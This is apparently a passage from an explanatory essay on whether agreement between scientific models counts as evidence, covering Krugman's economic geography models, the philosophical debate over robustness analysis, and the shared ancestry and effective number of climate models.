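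### Whether agreement between models counts in the same way

Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, argues that it does. A physicist who wants to know how fast an object will be moving after falling for one second can drop one and point a radar gun at it, or can calculate the answer from a model of gravity. If the model is a good one, its answer of about 10 metres per second is also a reason to believe the claim. Probability theory has no separate rule for evidence from models. For any two reports:

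joint likelihood ratio = (ratio of report 1) × (ratio of report 2) × S₁/S₂

S₁ is the rate at which the two reports occur together when the claim is true, divided by the rate expected if they were independent. S₂ is the same ratio when the claim is false. In the example with a shared flaw, independent reports would have a joint ratio of 2.7 × 2.7, or 7.3. The flaw leaves S₁ at 1 but raises S₂ to 1.32, which lowers the joint ratio to 7.3/1.32, the 5.5 in the table. A model's idealizations can raise S₂ in the same way as a badly prepared sample.

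The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected that models are "different ways of doing the same thing", often alternatives to one another and sometimes contradictory. Two thermometers can both be right, but if one epidemic model assumes that everybody mixes evenly and another assumes that people mix mostly within households, at most one assumption is true.

In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) uses this point against Schupbach's claim that his account covers models. Molecules would explain why grains jiggle, but the fact that a vaccine will end an epidemic does not explain why a computer model implies that it will. The explanation also requires that the models be adequate for this question, and not just by luck. Suppose two models make incompatible assumptions. If the difference matters, they cannot both be adequate except by luck. If it doesn't matter, they were bound to agree, so there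 was no rival explanation for the second model to rule out. Harris argues that being unsure which case holds does not help, because Schupbach's conditions fail in both.

Harris allows that such agreement can still be evidence. She imagines a detective questioning a room of people, only one of whom witnessed a murder. Each additional person who names the same suspect makes it more likely that the witness is among those who named that suspect. Suppose there are four people in the room and four equally likely suspects, the witness tells the truth, and the other three guess at random. The likelihood ratio for the suspect's guilt is 2.3 after one person names them, 5 after two and 13 after three. If all four agree, the suspect is certainly guilty, because one of the four is the witness.

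This is another form of Levins's argument about a complete list of alternatives. It works because the detective knows that the room contains a witness. Modellers seldom know that any of their models is adequate, and the models may all leave out the same thing.

Dethier seems right that models and measurements obey the same rules of probability, but the numbers are usually much harder to find for models. An experimenter can estimate b for an instrument by testing it on known quantities. A modeller can do this only for models whose past predictions have been checked, such as a model of the solar system that predicts eclipses. Models also break the assumption that a sound method always reports a true result, since a model may leave out whatever makes R true.

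But we can calculate the limit of 1/q without knowing b. If biologists in the 1970s had thought there was an even chance that some shared simplification was making group selection look weak, agreement among twelve models, or even a thousand, could at most have doubled the odds that it really was weak.

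## Economic models of why industry clusters

Economists spend much of their time deriving familiar results from slightly different assumptions. They tend to ignore the complaint that a model is unrealistic unless the critic builds a second model to test whether changing the assumption changes the result. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, defended this practice as a form of robustness analysis. Their main example is a family of models of why manufacturing concentrates in a few regions.

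### Krugman's model

Following Alfred Marshall, economists had already argued that a single industry clusters because neighbouring firms share a pool of skilled workers, support specialized suppliers and learn from one another. In *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography*, Krugman (1991) asked instead why manufacturing in general might concentrate in one part of a country and leave the rest to farming.

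His model has two identical regions. The farmers are split evenly between them and cannot move, while factory workers go wherever their wages buy more. Each firm makes one product and has a fixed cost as well as a cost per unit, so making more lowers the average cost. Each firm therefore earns more by making its product in one region and shipping some of it to the other.

A firm saves on shipping by locating where most of its customers are. Factory workers are customers too, so the larger market is wherever most of the firms already are. Workers also gain from living near the factories, because they avoid shipping costs on much of what they buy. Competition encourages firms to spread out, since a firm in the region with few factories has few rivals for the local farmers' business.

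Three numbers determine which effect is stronger:

- μ is the share of income that people spend on manufactured goods.
- σ measures how readily consumers switch between products. If σ is 4, a firm that raises its price by 1% sells about 4% fewer units.
- τ is the fraction of a shipment that arrives in the other region.

The last number, τ, is the fraction of shipped goods that arrives. Krugman made the odd assumption that transport uses up the rest, as if the goods were icebergs melting on the way. If τ is 0.75, a firm has to ship four units for three to arrive. This assumption meant he didn't have to model a transport industry.

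To find out when concentration lasts, Krugman imagined that all the factories were in one region, the core, and asked whether a single firm would gain by moving to the other, the periphery. Suppose μ is 0.3 and σ is 4. The core then has 65% of the country's income: half of the 70% that farmers earn and all of the 30% that factory workers earn. A firm that moves has to pay higher wages, because its workers must import nearly all their manufactured goods, and it raises its price in proportion. It sells less in the core and more in the periphery, where its rivals have to pay for shipping.

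| If one firm moves to the periphery | 75% of a shipment arrives | 50% of a shipment arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wages it must pay | 9% | 23% |
| Sales in the core, as a multiple of a core firm's | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Sales in the periphery, as a multiple of a core firm's | 1.83 | 4.29 |
| Total sales, as a multiple of a core firm's | 0.85 | 1.54 |
| Total sales it needs to break even | 1.09 | 1.23 |

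With cheap transport the firm would lose money by moving, so the concentration lasts. With expensive transport it would make a profit, and other firms would follow. In general, concentration lasts if:

½ τ^(μσ) × [(1 + μ)τ^(σ−1) + (1 − μ)τ^(1−σ)] < 1

For these values of μ and σ, the boundary is at a τ of about 0.58. Krugman also computed the case where the factories start out almost evenly divided. Workers drift back toward an even division if half of each shipment arrives, but toward whichever region has more workers if three-quarters arrives.

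This matches what geographers had long said about the United States. In the early nineteenth century most Americans farmed, factories gained little from being large, and transport was expensive, so small towns served the areas around them. Railways and mass production then made it profitable to supply the whole country from a few places. In the model, the region that gets the industry may have had only a slight head start.

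### Three kinds of assumption

Kuorikoski and colleagues divide the assumptions of such a model into three kinds:

- Substantial assumptions describe the cause that the modeller wants to study, and she hopes they are roughly true. In Krugman's model they are economies of scale, imperfect competition, costly transport, and a mixture of people who can move and people who can't.
- Galilean assumptions remove other causes that probably matter, so that the modeller can study one cause by itself. For example, Krugman assumed that shipping farm produce costs nothing.
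- Tractability assumptions make the mathematics solvable, and the modeller hopes that they have no effect on the result. Examples are the melting goods and a formula for consumers' tastes that keeps σ the same at every price.

One statement can belong to two of these categories. The iceberg assumption, for example, contains the realistic claim that goods are costly to ship and the unrealistic claim that they melt in transit.

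Modellers usually trust their substantial assumptions more than their tractability assumptions. If the result still follows when a modeller replaces the assumption that goods melt in transit with another false description of transport costs, the result did not depend on melting, and she has more reason to think it comes from the substantial assumptions. The replacement need not be more realistic, but it should be wrong in a different way. Kuorikoski and colleagues call two tractability assumptions independent if modellers have no positive reason to expect both to distort the result in the same way.

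They do not claim that this makes up for a lack of data. If nothing supported the substantial assumptions, agreement between the models would be worthless. In *The epistemic value of independent lies*, Harris (2021) objects to their account of independence because the models share a core. Harris also constructs a more plausible version of the argument and finds that it too is unsound in most cases, if not all.

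### What later models replaced

In 2002 Gianmarco Ottaviano and colleagues changed two assumptions at once that Krugman had made to keep his model tractable. They used a different formula for tastes, in which consumers' willingness to switch products varies with the price, and they replaced the assumption that goods melt in transit with a transport charge proportional to distance. Industry still concentrated under the same broad conditions, and a small change in transport costs could still suddenly shift where it was located. But a temporary shock could no longer permanently change the location of industry, as it can in Krugman's model.

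In 2003, Forslid and Ottaviano modified Krugman's model so that firms employ immobile workers as well as the mobile ones Krugman assumed, and industry still concentrated under the same conditions. Puga had found in 1999 that industry concentrates gradually instead of suddenly if the growing region becomes congested or if firms differ from one another. The claim that industry concentrates when transport is cheap is therefore more robust than the claim that it does so suddenly.

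Ideally, an economist would replace the iceberg assumption and leave everything else alone, but Lisciandra (2017), in *Robustness analysis and tractability in modeling*, explains why this is difficult. When goods melt in transit, a firm that raises its price by 1% raises the delivered price by 1% everywhere, so customers in both regions respond alike. Suppose instead that a product costs $10 at the factory and shipping adds a flat $10. A 1% increase at the factory then raises the distant customer's price by only 0.5%. The firm now faces a different kind of demand in each region, and Krugman's equations no longer work. Changing tastes and transport together, as the 2002 model did, avoids this problem. But the 2002 model alone cannot show which change removed the permanent effect of temporary shocks.

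The most informative result came from a model in which Krugman's conclusion failed. In 2004 Ottaviano and Thisse described the effect of adding a cost for shipping farm produce. Industry never concentrates if this cost is high. If it is low, industry concentrates when the cost of shipping manufactured goods is neither very high nor very low.

Even a small cost of shipping farm produce can keep complete concentration from lasting. If 5% of farm produce in the example above is lost on the way to the core, complete concentration lasts only when between about 64% and 92% of manufactured goods arrive. If 10% is lost, it does not last at any cost of shipping manufactured goods. Workers in the core have to import some of their food, which makes living there more expensive, so a firm that leaves does not have to pay much more to attract workers. When 75% of manufactured goods arrive, the extra wages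 fall from 9% to 1%, and moving becomes profitable.

Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that Krugman's result is not robust to this change, but they deny that this refutes the link between his cause and his result. In their view, Ottaviano and Thisse discovered another cause that affects where firms locate, and the link still holds when that cause is absent. This fairly describes what economists learned, but Krugman had introduced both free farm transport and melting as "strong assumptions" that he made "for tractability". He wanted to avoid a sudden jump in the equations where one region begins to import food, and he regarded that jump as an artefact of having only two regions.

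Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that modellers may reclassify an assumption after seeing its effect. This makes the record of tractability assumptions look better than it is, because modellers can move an assumption that turns out to matter into another category. Fuller objects more generally that the three categories sort assumptions mostly by why a modeller made them. He thinks the important question is whether a clearly better assumption is available. If economists can measure the cost of shipping grain, they should put that cost into the model instead of comparing several false values.

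### "Buyer beware"

In *Buyer beware* (2011), the philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova rejected the 2010 argument and concluded that robustness analysis is best regarded as "a method of discovery rather than confirmation".

Alexandrova and Odenbaugh objected first that modellers replace only some of their false assumptions. Even if an economist shows that concentration does not depend on assuming that goods melt in transit, or on one formula for consumers' tastes, the model still contains many other idealizations, and the result may depend on any of them. They held that robustness analysis can confirm a causal claim only if it disposes of every false assumption, a condition they called absolute robustness.

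Many of the assumptions that modellers substitute for an idealization are idealizations themselves. Odenbaugh, in *Robustness Redux*, later turned this into a dilemma. If the replacement is true, the modeller can rely on the improved model and does not need robustness. If it is another idealization, her result still follows from a false assumption.

They also doubted that the models are independent. Modellers choose replacements from a standard set of tools, and they often choose ones that yield the theorem they want. A result may then pass every test because all the models use the same framework.

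One example is the revenue equivalence theorem, which states that under certain conditions different kinds of auction raise the same amount on average. Suppose two bidders each value a painting at some amount between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. If the winner pays her own bid, each bidder does best to offer half of what the painting is worth to her. The higher value averages $66.67, so the seller receives $33.33 on average. If the winner pays the loser's bid, each bidder does best to offer the full value, so the seller receives the lower value, which also averages $33.33.

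The theorem holds under many changes to its assumptions, but it requires that one bidder's valuation reveal nothing about another's, which is often false. For instance, companies bidding for the right to drill in an oil field are all estimating the value of the same oil.

The other example is Horn's model of how one tree species replaces another in a forest. Horn checked that the result did not depend on the assumption that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one, but he did not check whether it depended on his other false assumptions.

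Alexandrova and Odenbaugh suggest that robustness analysis helps scientists write templates for causal claims instead of providing confirmation. A template has the form "in some situation, feature F causes behaviour B", and doesn't specify which situations it applies to. Krugman's model would supply the template that cheaper transport causes industry to concentrate. An economist would have to fill in the details for a particular country and test the completed claim against data.

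### The reply

In *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) answered that they had never claimed that modelling without new data could confirm anything empirically. They regarded the choice of the word "confirmation" as mostly a matter of terminology. Their claim was that robustness analysis can justify more confidence that a result follows from the substantial assumptions.

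They thought absolute robustness was an impossible standard because every model contains idealizations. If one false assumption prevented a model from representing a cause, a physicist who used a slightly inaccurate value for the strength of gravity would not be representing gravity at all. Confidence should therefore come in degrees. By this standard, Horn's single test was far too little, though not worthless in principle.

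The auction theorem did not worry them either, because economists know that it depends on an assumption that is often false. Robustness analysis had identified that assumption, and nobody should believe the theorem's conclusion about auctions where the assumption is false.

On independence, Kuorikoski and colleagues emphasized that robustness analysis is the work of a whole community. One economist may choose only assumptions that preserve her theorem, but her rivals have an incentive to show that it is fragile. Kuorikoski and colleagues guessed that the incentive to break important results was, if anything, stronger than the incentive to preserve them, but they had no data. The group selection models are a reason for caution, because some of those modellers wanted group selection to work and still made the assumptions that weakened it.

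Kuorikoski and colleagues also questioned the idea of templates. If a template has no causal content of its own, it is unclear how filling in the details of a case could produce new causal knowledge. Economists use a particular template because they think it roughly describes what people and firms do. This is a good point, but it explains why economists consider a model worth testing, and Alexandrova and Odenbaugh could accept that. Kuorikoski and colleagues took no position on whether Krugman's result is true of real economies.

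### Results that come from the framework

Nancy Cartwright had raised a related problem in 2006. She compared economic models with the kind of experiment Galileo made famous, which removes disturbances such as friction to show what one cause does by itself. A modeller can remove disturbances by assumption, but she must then add enough mathematical structure to derive a result, and the result may come from that structure. Cartwright complained that economists rarely vary these structural assumptions, even though they are the ones that most need to be varied. In 2009 she argued that the common framework of economic models "overconstrains" their results.

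In Krugman's model, a firm sets its price at σ/(σ − 1) times the cost of making one more unit, where σ measures how willing consumers are to switch between products. If σ is 4, the price is 1.33 times that cost. Competition from new firms eliminates profit, so the average cost per unit equals the price and is also 1.33 times the cost of one more unit. Krugman uses this ratio to measure economies of scale. An economist therefore cannot strengthen economies of scale in the model without also making consumers less willing to switch products and giving firms more power over prices.

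According to Kuorikoski and colleagues, the robust result is that industry concentrates when economies of scale are large, firms have strong market power and transport costs are low. In Krugman's model the first two are the same condition, set by σ, so varying σ cannot show whether one matters without the other. The model also implies that every firm makes the same quantity however large its market is, so a region's industry can grow only by adding firms.

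Later models removed some of these constraints. In the 2002 model, for example, prices depend on how many firms are nearby. This partly answers Cartwright, since it is the kind of test she said economists neglect. But economists usually keep the assumptions that people pursue their aims consistently and that markets reach an equilibrium. Kuorikoski and colleagues said they shared the concern about common frameworks to some extent. They agreed that no amount of robustness analysis could help a field that never questioned its core assumptions, but denied that economics was such a field.

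### What the two sides still dispute

Both sides agree that robustness analysis cannot replace data and that a model's substantial assumptions need support from other sources. They disagree about whether replacing some of the model's idealizations has any value when others remain.

Suppose a model has ten doubtful assumptions, and its result has an independent 10% chance of depending on each. The chance that the result depends on none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If later models show that three are harmless, the chance rises to 0.9⁷, or 48%. Kuorikoski and colleagues are right that this is progress, though it would not count under a demand for absolute robustness. But the gain is small, and the result is still more likely than not to depend on a doubtful assumption. In his recent defence of robustness, Lehtinen similarly claims only that it raises the probability of a result, not that it makes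 the result probable.

The calculation is also generous because it treats the doubts as separate. A flaw in the framework that all the models share would remain after every replacement.

Fuller and Schulz (2021) argue in *Idealizations and Partitions* that a modeller can dispose of many idealizations together when the alternatives cover all the possibilities in the right way, as in Levins's complete list. They acknowledge that this is only sometimes the case. The alternatives tried in models of industry are far from a complete list. Ottaviano and his colleagues tried two formulas for tastes and two for transport costs, out of an unlimited number.

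Even a complete list would not show how much of the clustering in real countries Krugman's mechanism explains. The shared workers, suppliers and knowledge that Marshall described could also draw firms together, so a map of factories cannot show which mechanism is responsible. A better test would use a prediction that Krugman's model makes and Marshall's account does not, such as that industry will spread out again where the cost of shipping manufactured goods between regions has risen.

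## Climate models that share code and ideas

Economists can list the assumptions of their models of industry, but it is hard to say more about how much the models have in common. Climate scientists can be more exact because they can measure each model's errors against observations from the whole planet and trace where much of its code came from.

Climate scientists rely heavily on agreement between models. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reported that models were "unanimous in their prediction of substantial climate warming" if greenhouse gases increase. Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, quotes this passage and cites a survey of six leading climate journals, which found 118 articles that treated such agreement as a reason for confidence.

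### How a climate model works

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes, typically 100 to 300 kilometres wide and 1 to 10 kilometres thick. Each box has a temperature, a pressure and other quantities, and the computer uses the physics of heat and moving fluids to calculate how neighbouring boxes affect one another at each time step. Most models treat the ocean in a similar way and add sea ice and land. Energy arrives from the sun mainly as visible light and leaves the Earth as infrared radiation. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared much more strongly than visible light, so adding them warms the surface.

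Many clouds are far smaller than one of a climate model's grid boxes, so the model cannot compute them individually. Modellers replace them with a parameterization, a rule that estimates the combined effect of the clouds in a box from average conditions there. They do the same for ocean mixing and rising columns of warm air. These rules contain numbers that nobody knows exactly, and modellers often tune these values until the model reproduces the observed climate.

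Modellers commonly measure a model's climate sensitivity, which is how much the simulated planet eventually warms when its carbon dioxide is doubled. Running the model until the ocean finishes warming takes a lot of computing, so they often quadruple the carbon dioxide all at once and record the temperature change after 150 simulated years instead (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2024).

An ensemble is a group of models that run the same experiments. The best known come from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), whose third, fifth and sixth phases are called CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6. Researchers call these ensembles of opportunity because they consist of whatever models the world's modelling centres chose to contribute, and nobody selected the models to cover the plausible ways of representing the climate.

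Many of the models are related. For example, the New Zealand Earth System Model shares its development with a British model. A centre that wants a new model often copies an existing one, changes parts of it and gives it a new name. Centres also exchange whole components, such as an ocean or atmosphere model, and program the same published parameterizations into otherwise separate models. They check their models against many of the same observations.

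### Tracing the family tree

Masson and Knutti (2011), in *Climate model genealogy*, looked for relationships between climate models by comparing their output. They used control simulations, in which outside influences such as greenhouse gases stay constant, and measured how similarly temperature or rainfall varied across space and time in different models. They then grouped the most similar models and combined those groups into larger ones. Models from the same institution came out close together, as did models with versions of the same atmospheric component and successive versions of one model.

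In *Climate model genealogy: Generation CMIP5 and how we got there*, Knutti and colleagues (2013) found that the next ensemble agreed better with observations than earlier ones and no longer included the poorest models. But most of the new models were closely tied to their predecessors, so agreement between the two generations does not count as two independent tests.

Two models can produce similar output because both are accurate, so similar output does not prove that they are related. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, cite an experiment with models of water flow in which researchers knew how the models' code was related but could not fully reconstruct these relationships from the output.

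Kuma and his co-authors therefore traced the code itself, using published papers, CMIP's records and modelling centres' websites. They covered 167 models, 114 of which had taken part in CMIP, and focused on how each model represents atmospheric physics. They defined a family as all models descended from the same oldest ancestor. In the finished work, which has the same title (Kuma 2023), they counted 12 main families.

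The number of model families depends partly on judgement. The two largest, the American CCM and the European ECMWF, have a common ancestor, but the researchers counted them separately because they split in the 1980s and have each become large and varied.

The families differ in size. In the 2022 draft, CCM has 28 models in CMIP and ECMWF has 23, while several families have fewer than four. Three families supplied about 70% of the model runs in CMIP6, whereas the three largest contributors supplied 52% in CMIP5 and 50% in CMIP3. Kuma and colleagues connect the dominance of a few families with access to code. Anyone can download the CCM code, and many European centres have a licence for ECMWF's, but most other centres do not share theirs. A family can therefore dominate an ensemble because its code was easy to get, whether or not it was the best available.

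### How many independent models there are

Averaging models cancels much of their error if the errors are unrelated, but less if the errors tend to go in the same direction. A simple formula gives the number of independent models that would be as useful as the actual ones.

Suppose n models estimate the same quantity. Let v be the average squared error of one model, and c the correlation between the errors of any two models, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The error of the ensemble's average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Squaring the sum gives n terms with an average of v and n(n − 1) products of two different errors with an average of cv. The average's expected squared error is therefore:

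[nv + n(n − 1)cv] / n² = v[1 + (n − 1)c] / n

For k independent models it would be v/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

k = n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

| Models in the ensemble | Effective number, c = 0 | Effective number, c = 0.1 | Effective number, c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 24 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| Limit as n grows | none | 10 | 3.3 |

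The effective number cannot exceed 1/c, just as a possible shared flaw limited how much support the agreement between Perrin's methods could provide. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes 24 models only about as useful as seven independent ones.

The formula assumes that a model is as likely to be too warm as too cold, so it does not account for a bias common to all the models. If a typical error is 1 °C and c is 0.1, the average of 24 models has a typical error of 0.37 °C, compared with 0.20 °C if the models were independent. Now suppose that leaving out the same process also makes every model 0.5 °C warmer. The average will then tend to be 0.5 °C too warm, however many models there are. This bias does not change how much the models disagree with one another, so only a comparison with observations, or a model that includes the missing process, could reveal it.

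In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) studied 24 models from CMIP3. For each of 35 quantities, such as rainfall, cloudiness and wind, they mapped the difference between each model's climate and the observed climate from 1979 to 1999. The models had many of the same errors in the same places. For winter rainfall, the correlation between one model's error map and the average error map of all the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.81.

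They then removed the part of each map that matched the average error, to look for similarities beyond the common bias. For one pair of models, the correlation between rainfall errors fell from 0.36 to −0.13.

Pennell and Reichler estimated the effective number of models in two ways, using the errors that remained after they removed the common bias. The first method compares errors at pairs of distant places. The fewer separate models there are, the more strongly errors at unrelated places tend to correlate by chance, so the amount of chance correlation indicates how many separate models there are. This method gave about 9. The second method, which uses the correlations between whole error maps, gave about 7.5. When they left the common bias in, the second method gave only 3 or 4.

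The figure of 7.5 is close to the 7.3 in the table, but this is a coincidence. If r² is the average squared correlation between two different models' error maps, their second method amounts to:

n / [1 + (n − 1)r²]

The method squares each correlation, so −0.3 counts as much as 0.3, although errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. A result of 7.5 from 24 models corresponds to correlations of about 0.3 in size, some positive and some negative. The method therefore measures how many distinct patterns of error the models contain, but not how accurate their average is.

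Pennell and Reichler found nine pairs of models with significantly similar errors, and in each pair the models came from the same centre or shared code. But leaving out six of these models raised the effective number of models by less than 10%, so most of the similarity must have another source. They suggest that modellers everywhere use similar resolutions, numerical methods and parameterizations. Removing duplicated code from an ensemble would leave these shared ideas in place.

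New models of the same kind also add little information. Pennell and Reichler calculated that a 25th model would have increased the information in the ensemble by 1% to 1.5%, compared with about 4% if the models had been independent.

### Parker's doubts about agreement

In *When Climate Models Agree*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2011) asked what scientists may conclude when every model in an ensemble supports the same hypothesis about the future climate. She considered hypotheses that scientists want to investigate and don't already think very likely or very unlikely. She examined arguments that agreement shows such a hypothesis is probably true, justifies a significant increase in confidence in it, or makes the evidence for it more secure. She concluded that none of these arguments succeeded for the climate models of the time.

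A hypothesis that all the models support would probably be true if at least one of the models was probably right about it. This condition is a version of Levins's complete list. The way scientists assemble ensembles may not meet it, because each centre tries to build the most accurate model it can. The result is "a collection of best guesses", a phrase of Parker's that Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) adopt in *Multi model ensembles in climate science*. They argue that best guesses are not enough to cover the full range of uncertainty, because they may all leave out the same unlikely but real possibility.

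Scientists can check climate models only against past and present climates, and they expect the future climate to differ in ways that matter. This limits how much a model's past accuracy can add to the case for trusting its projections.

Shared assumptions also weaken the argument that agreement among models should increase confidence in a hypothesis. The models omit some of the same processes and simplify others in the same way, so when one model is wrong about something, another is more likely to be wrong about it too. Parker concludes that the value of agreement as evidence is largely unknown, not that agreement counts against a hypothesis.

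Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, agrees with much of this but thinks that Parker misidentifies the problem. Suppose the question is whether climate sensitivity lies between 1.5 and 4.5 °C or outside that range, and all ten models in an ensemble put it inside. Dethier assumes that each model is only 1.5 times as likely to give this result if sensitivity is inside the range as if it is outside, which is weak evidence. If the models were independent, their joint likelihood ratio would be 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. He then assumes that what the models share makes their agreement five times as likely if sensitivity is outside the range. This reduces the ratio to about 12, which is still enough to raise a probability of 50% to 92%.

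However, agreement among models cannot help researchers choose between overlapping ranges. If every model gives a sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, then every model also gives one between 1 and 5 °C, so their agreement is no reason to prefer either range. Dethier thinks that most questions at the forefront of climate science are of this kind, and that researchers should answer them by looking at the distribution of the models' results. Perrin could use agreement to narrow down Avogadro's number because he had fairly good limits on the error of each experiment, which climate scientists rarely have for their models.

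Dethier is right that related models can still provide strong evidence on a yes-or-no question, but his example depends on the factor of five, which he made up. For the ratio to be 12, the chance that all ten models agree on a falsehood must be no more than about 1 in 12. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a missing process has pushed them all into the same wrong range should not accept a ratio above 5. Dethier replies that checks against observations would probably have exposed a flaw that serious, and that models are usually wrong in different ways. This is a good reply for quantities scientists have been able to check, but a weaker one for a future climate unlike any in the records.

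### Lloyd's case for the common core

Lloyd thinks philosophers have concentrated too much on what models predict and too little on what they contain. All the models that simulate greenhouse warming share a causal core, the equations for how greenhouse gases absorb and emit radiation. They combine it with different treatments of clouds, ocean mixing and other processes. In what she calls model robustness, scientists have evidence of several kinds:

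- Laboratory experiments support the core. John Tyndall showed in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide and some other gases absorb heat.
- Observations support the parts that vary. Measurements of moisture and droplet size may support one model's treatment of clouds, for instance, while other measurements support another's.
- The models' shared result matches what happened to the climate.

Lloyd describes 58 simulations of the twentieth century, run with 14 models, that included human and natural causes. Their average closely followed the observed warming of about 0.8 °C. Another 19 simulations, run with five models, included only natural causes such as volcanic eruptions, and their temperatures for the late twentieth century were too low.

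The pattern of warming is more informative about its cause than the total amount is. Extra greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. Scientists call such a pattern a fingerprint, and atmospheric measurements match the greenhouse gas fingerprint.

This answers much of the objection Orzack and Sober made to Levins, because the evidence comes from outside the models. It also provides separate support for the core, which the models of predators and industry often lacked. Lloyd expects climate models to share the core, and even to become more alike in how they represent it. She doesn't need them to be independent in the way Perrin's experiments were.

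But matching the temperature record is weaker evidence than it looks, because modellers already know the record and errors can cancel. Suppose that in one model greenhouse gases warm the planet by 1.2 °C over the century and particle pollution cools it by 0.4 °C, while in another the figures are 1.8 and 1.0. Both models produce the observed warming of 0.8 °C, but they will give very different forecasts if the air becomes cleaner. Lloyd quotes the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl on how reassuring the match seems, but Kiehl went on to criticize the inference from it.

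Fingerprints reduce this problem, since two wrong numbers that add up to the right total will not usually produce the right pattern at every height and in every region. Lloyd also claims that scientists gain some confirmation by testing the core with any variety of other assumptions. That may be true, but a small change in how a model treats clouds could add almost no confirmation.

Lloyd's conclusion is about what caused past warming, so it does not contradict Parker's, which is about the future. Lloyd illustrates the difference with measles. Exposure to the virus explains every case, but it is a poor predictor of who will fall ill. Similarly, the models could correctly attribute past warming to greenhouse gases and still be unreliable for predicting how much more there will be.

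### When an ensemble is like a sample

Climate scientists often apply statistics to an ensemble of models as if its members were a random sample. Critics such as the philosopher Eric Winsberg object that nobody drew the models at random from any population. Dethier (2022) answers in *When is an ensemble like a sample?* that random sampling is useful but not essential. A pollster who knows that her sample contains too many retired people can correct for it. She needs an accurate account of how her data relate to the population, and climate scientists likewise need an accurate account of how their models relate to the climate.

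His main example is the method that scientists use to divide past warming among its causes. They take the fingerprint of each cause from climate models and work out which mixture best fits the observations. With invented numbers, suppose that for every 1 °C by which greenhouse gases warm the surface, they cool the stratosphere by 1.5 °C, and that for every 1 °C by which the sun warms the surface, it warms the stratosphere by 0.5 °C. Observers find that the surface has warmed by 0.8 °C and the stratosphere has cooled by 1 °C. If g and s are the surface warming from greenhouse gases and from the sun, then:

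g + s = 0.8

−1.5g + 0.5s = −1

The solution is g = 0.7 and s = 0.1, so greenhouse gases caused seven-eighths of the surface warming. But if the models have exaggerated the cooling of the stratosphere, and the correct figure is 1 °C instead of 1.5 °C, correcting this error in the fingerprint changes the solution for the same observations to g = 0.93 and s = −0.13.

Ordinary statistical methods treat the fingerprints as exactly known. Some studies instead use the differences between models to estimate how uncertain each fingerprint is, which requires an assumption about how the models relate to the truth. The models may be scattered around the truth, in which case the average of enough models will be very accurate. Or the truth may behave like one more member of the ensemble, no more likely than any model to be at the centre. Comparisons with observations favour the second assumption.

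The choice makes a large difference to the expected error of the average. Suppose 24 models typically differ from their average by 1 °C. The average has a typical error of 0.2 °C if the models are scattered independently around the truth, but slightly more than 1 °C if the truth is like one more model.

The formula for the effective number gives the same answer. If the truth is like another model, half of each model's expected squared error comes from its own distance from the centre and half from the truth's distance from the centre. The truth's distance is the same for every model, so the correlation between two models' errors is 0.5. The 24 models are then equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise that number above 2.

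Methods that allow for uncertain fingerprints did better than ordinary ones when researchers tested them on data with known properties. The IPCC relied partly on a study that used such a method when it estimated in 2013 that human greenhouse gas emissions had warmed the planet by between 0.5 and 1.3 °C since 1951. Dethier warns that this success may not carry over to forecasts, because scientists learned how the models relate to the truth from the present climate, and that relationship may change as the planet warms.

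### What the case for warming rests on

Parker's *Climate Science* (2024) discusses how much the climate is warming, what is causing the warming, and what the climate will be like in the future. The answers to these three questions depend on agreement between models to very different degrees.

Thermometers show that the planet has warmed. Scientists have to correct the readings and fill gaps between weather stations, but they do not need climate models to agree. The evidence that greenhouse gases are the main cause includes laboratory physics and the observed fingerprints as well as the models. According to a 2011 review by Gabriele Hegerl and Francis Zwiers that Lloyd quotes, the conclusion holds with models ranging from very simple to very complex, and even with some methods that use no models. Changes in humidity and in the height of the lower atmosphere are also consistent with it. If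 all the large climate models shared a serious mistake about clouds, most of this evidence would remain.

The same physics implies that further emissions will cause further warming. The amount is harder to determine because warming changes clouds, which can then add to the warming or reduce it. Most of the difference between models' estimates of climate sensitivity comes from clouds, which are also where models depend most on parameterizations. Scientists can check these estimates against evidence from recent and ancient climates. They have much less evidence for checking a forecast of rainfall in one region late in this century, so a shared mistake would do the most harm in such forecasts.

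### Giving related models less weight

The simplest way to combine an ensemble is to give every model run the same weight, so a family with more members has more influence on the average. Suppose six models from one family give a climate sensitivity of 5 °C, and two unrelated models give 3 °C and 2.5 °C. The plain average is 4.4 °C. If each family has equal weight, the average is 3.5 °C.

Kuma and colleagues applied this kind of weighting to real ensembles. The plain average of climate sensitivity rose from 3.30 °C in CMIP5 to 3.78 °C in CMIP6. When they divided the weight according to the models' ancestry, the difference shrank from 0.47 °C to 0.06 °C. Much of the increase may therefore have come from the larger number of runs from sensitive models. In CMIP6, for example, every model in the British HadAM family was more sensitive than average.

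The weighting brought the two ensembles closer in some respects, but it widened the gap between their estimates of how strongly doubled carbon dioxide heats the planet before temperatures respond, from 114 to 186 milliwatts per square metre. Giving each institution or each country one vote made the ensembles' cloud and other feedbacks differ more than the plain average did. It would also be a mistake to choose a weighting because it makes CMIP5 and CMIP6 agree, since many of the newer models descend from the older ones and the two ensembles could agree and both be wrong.

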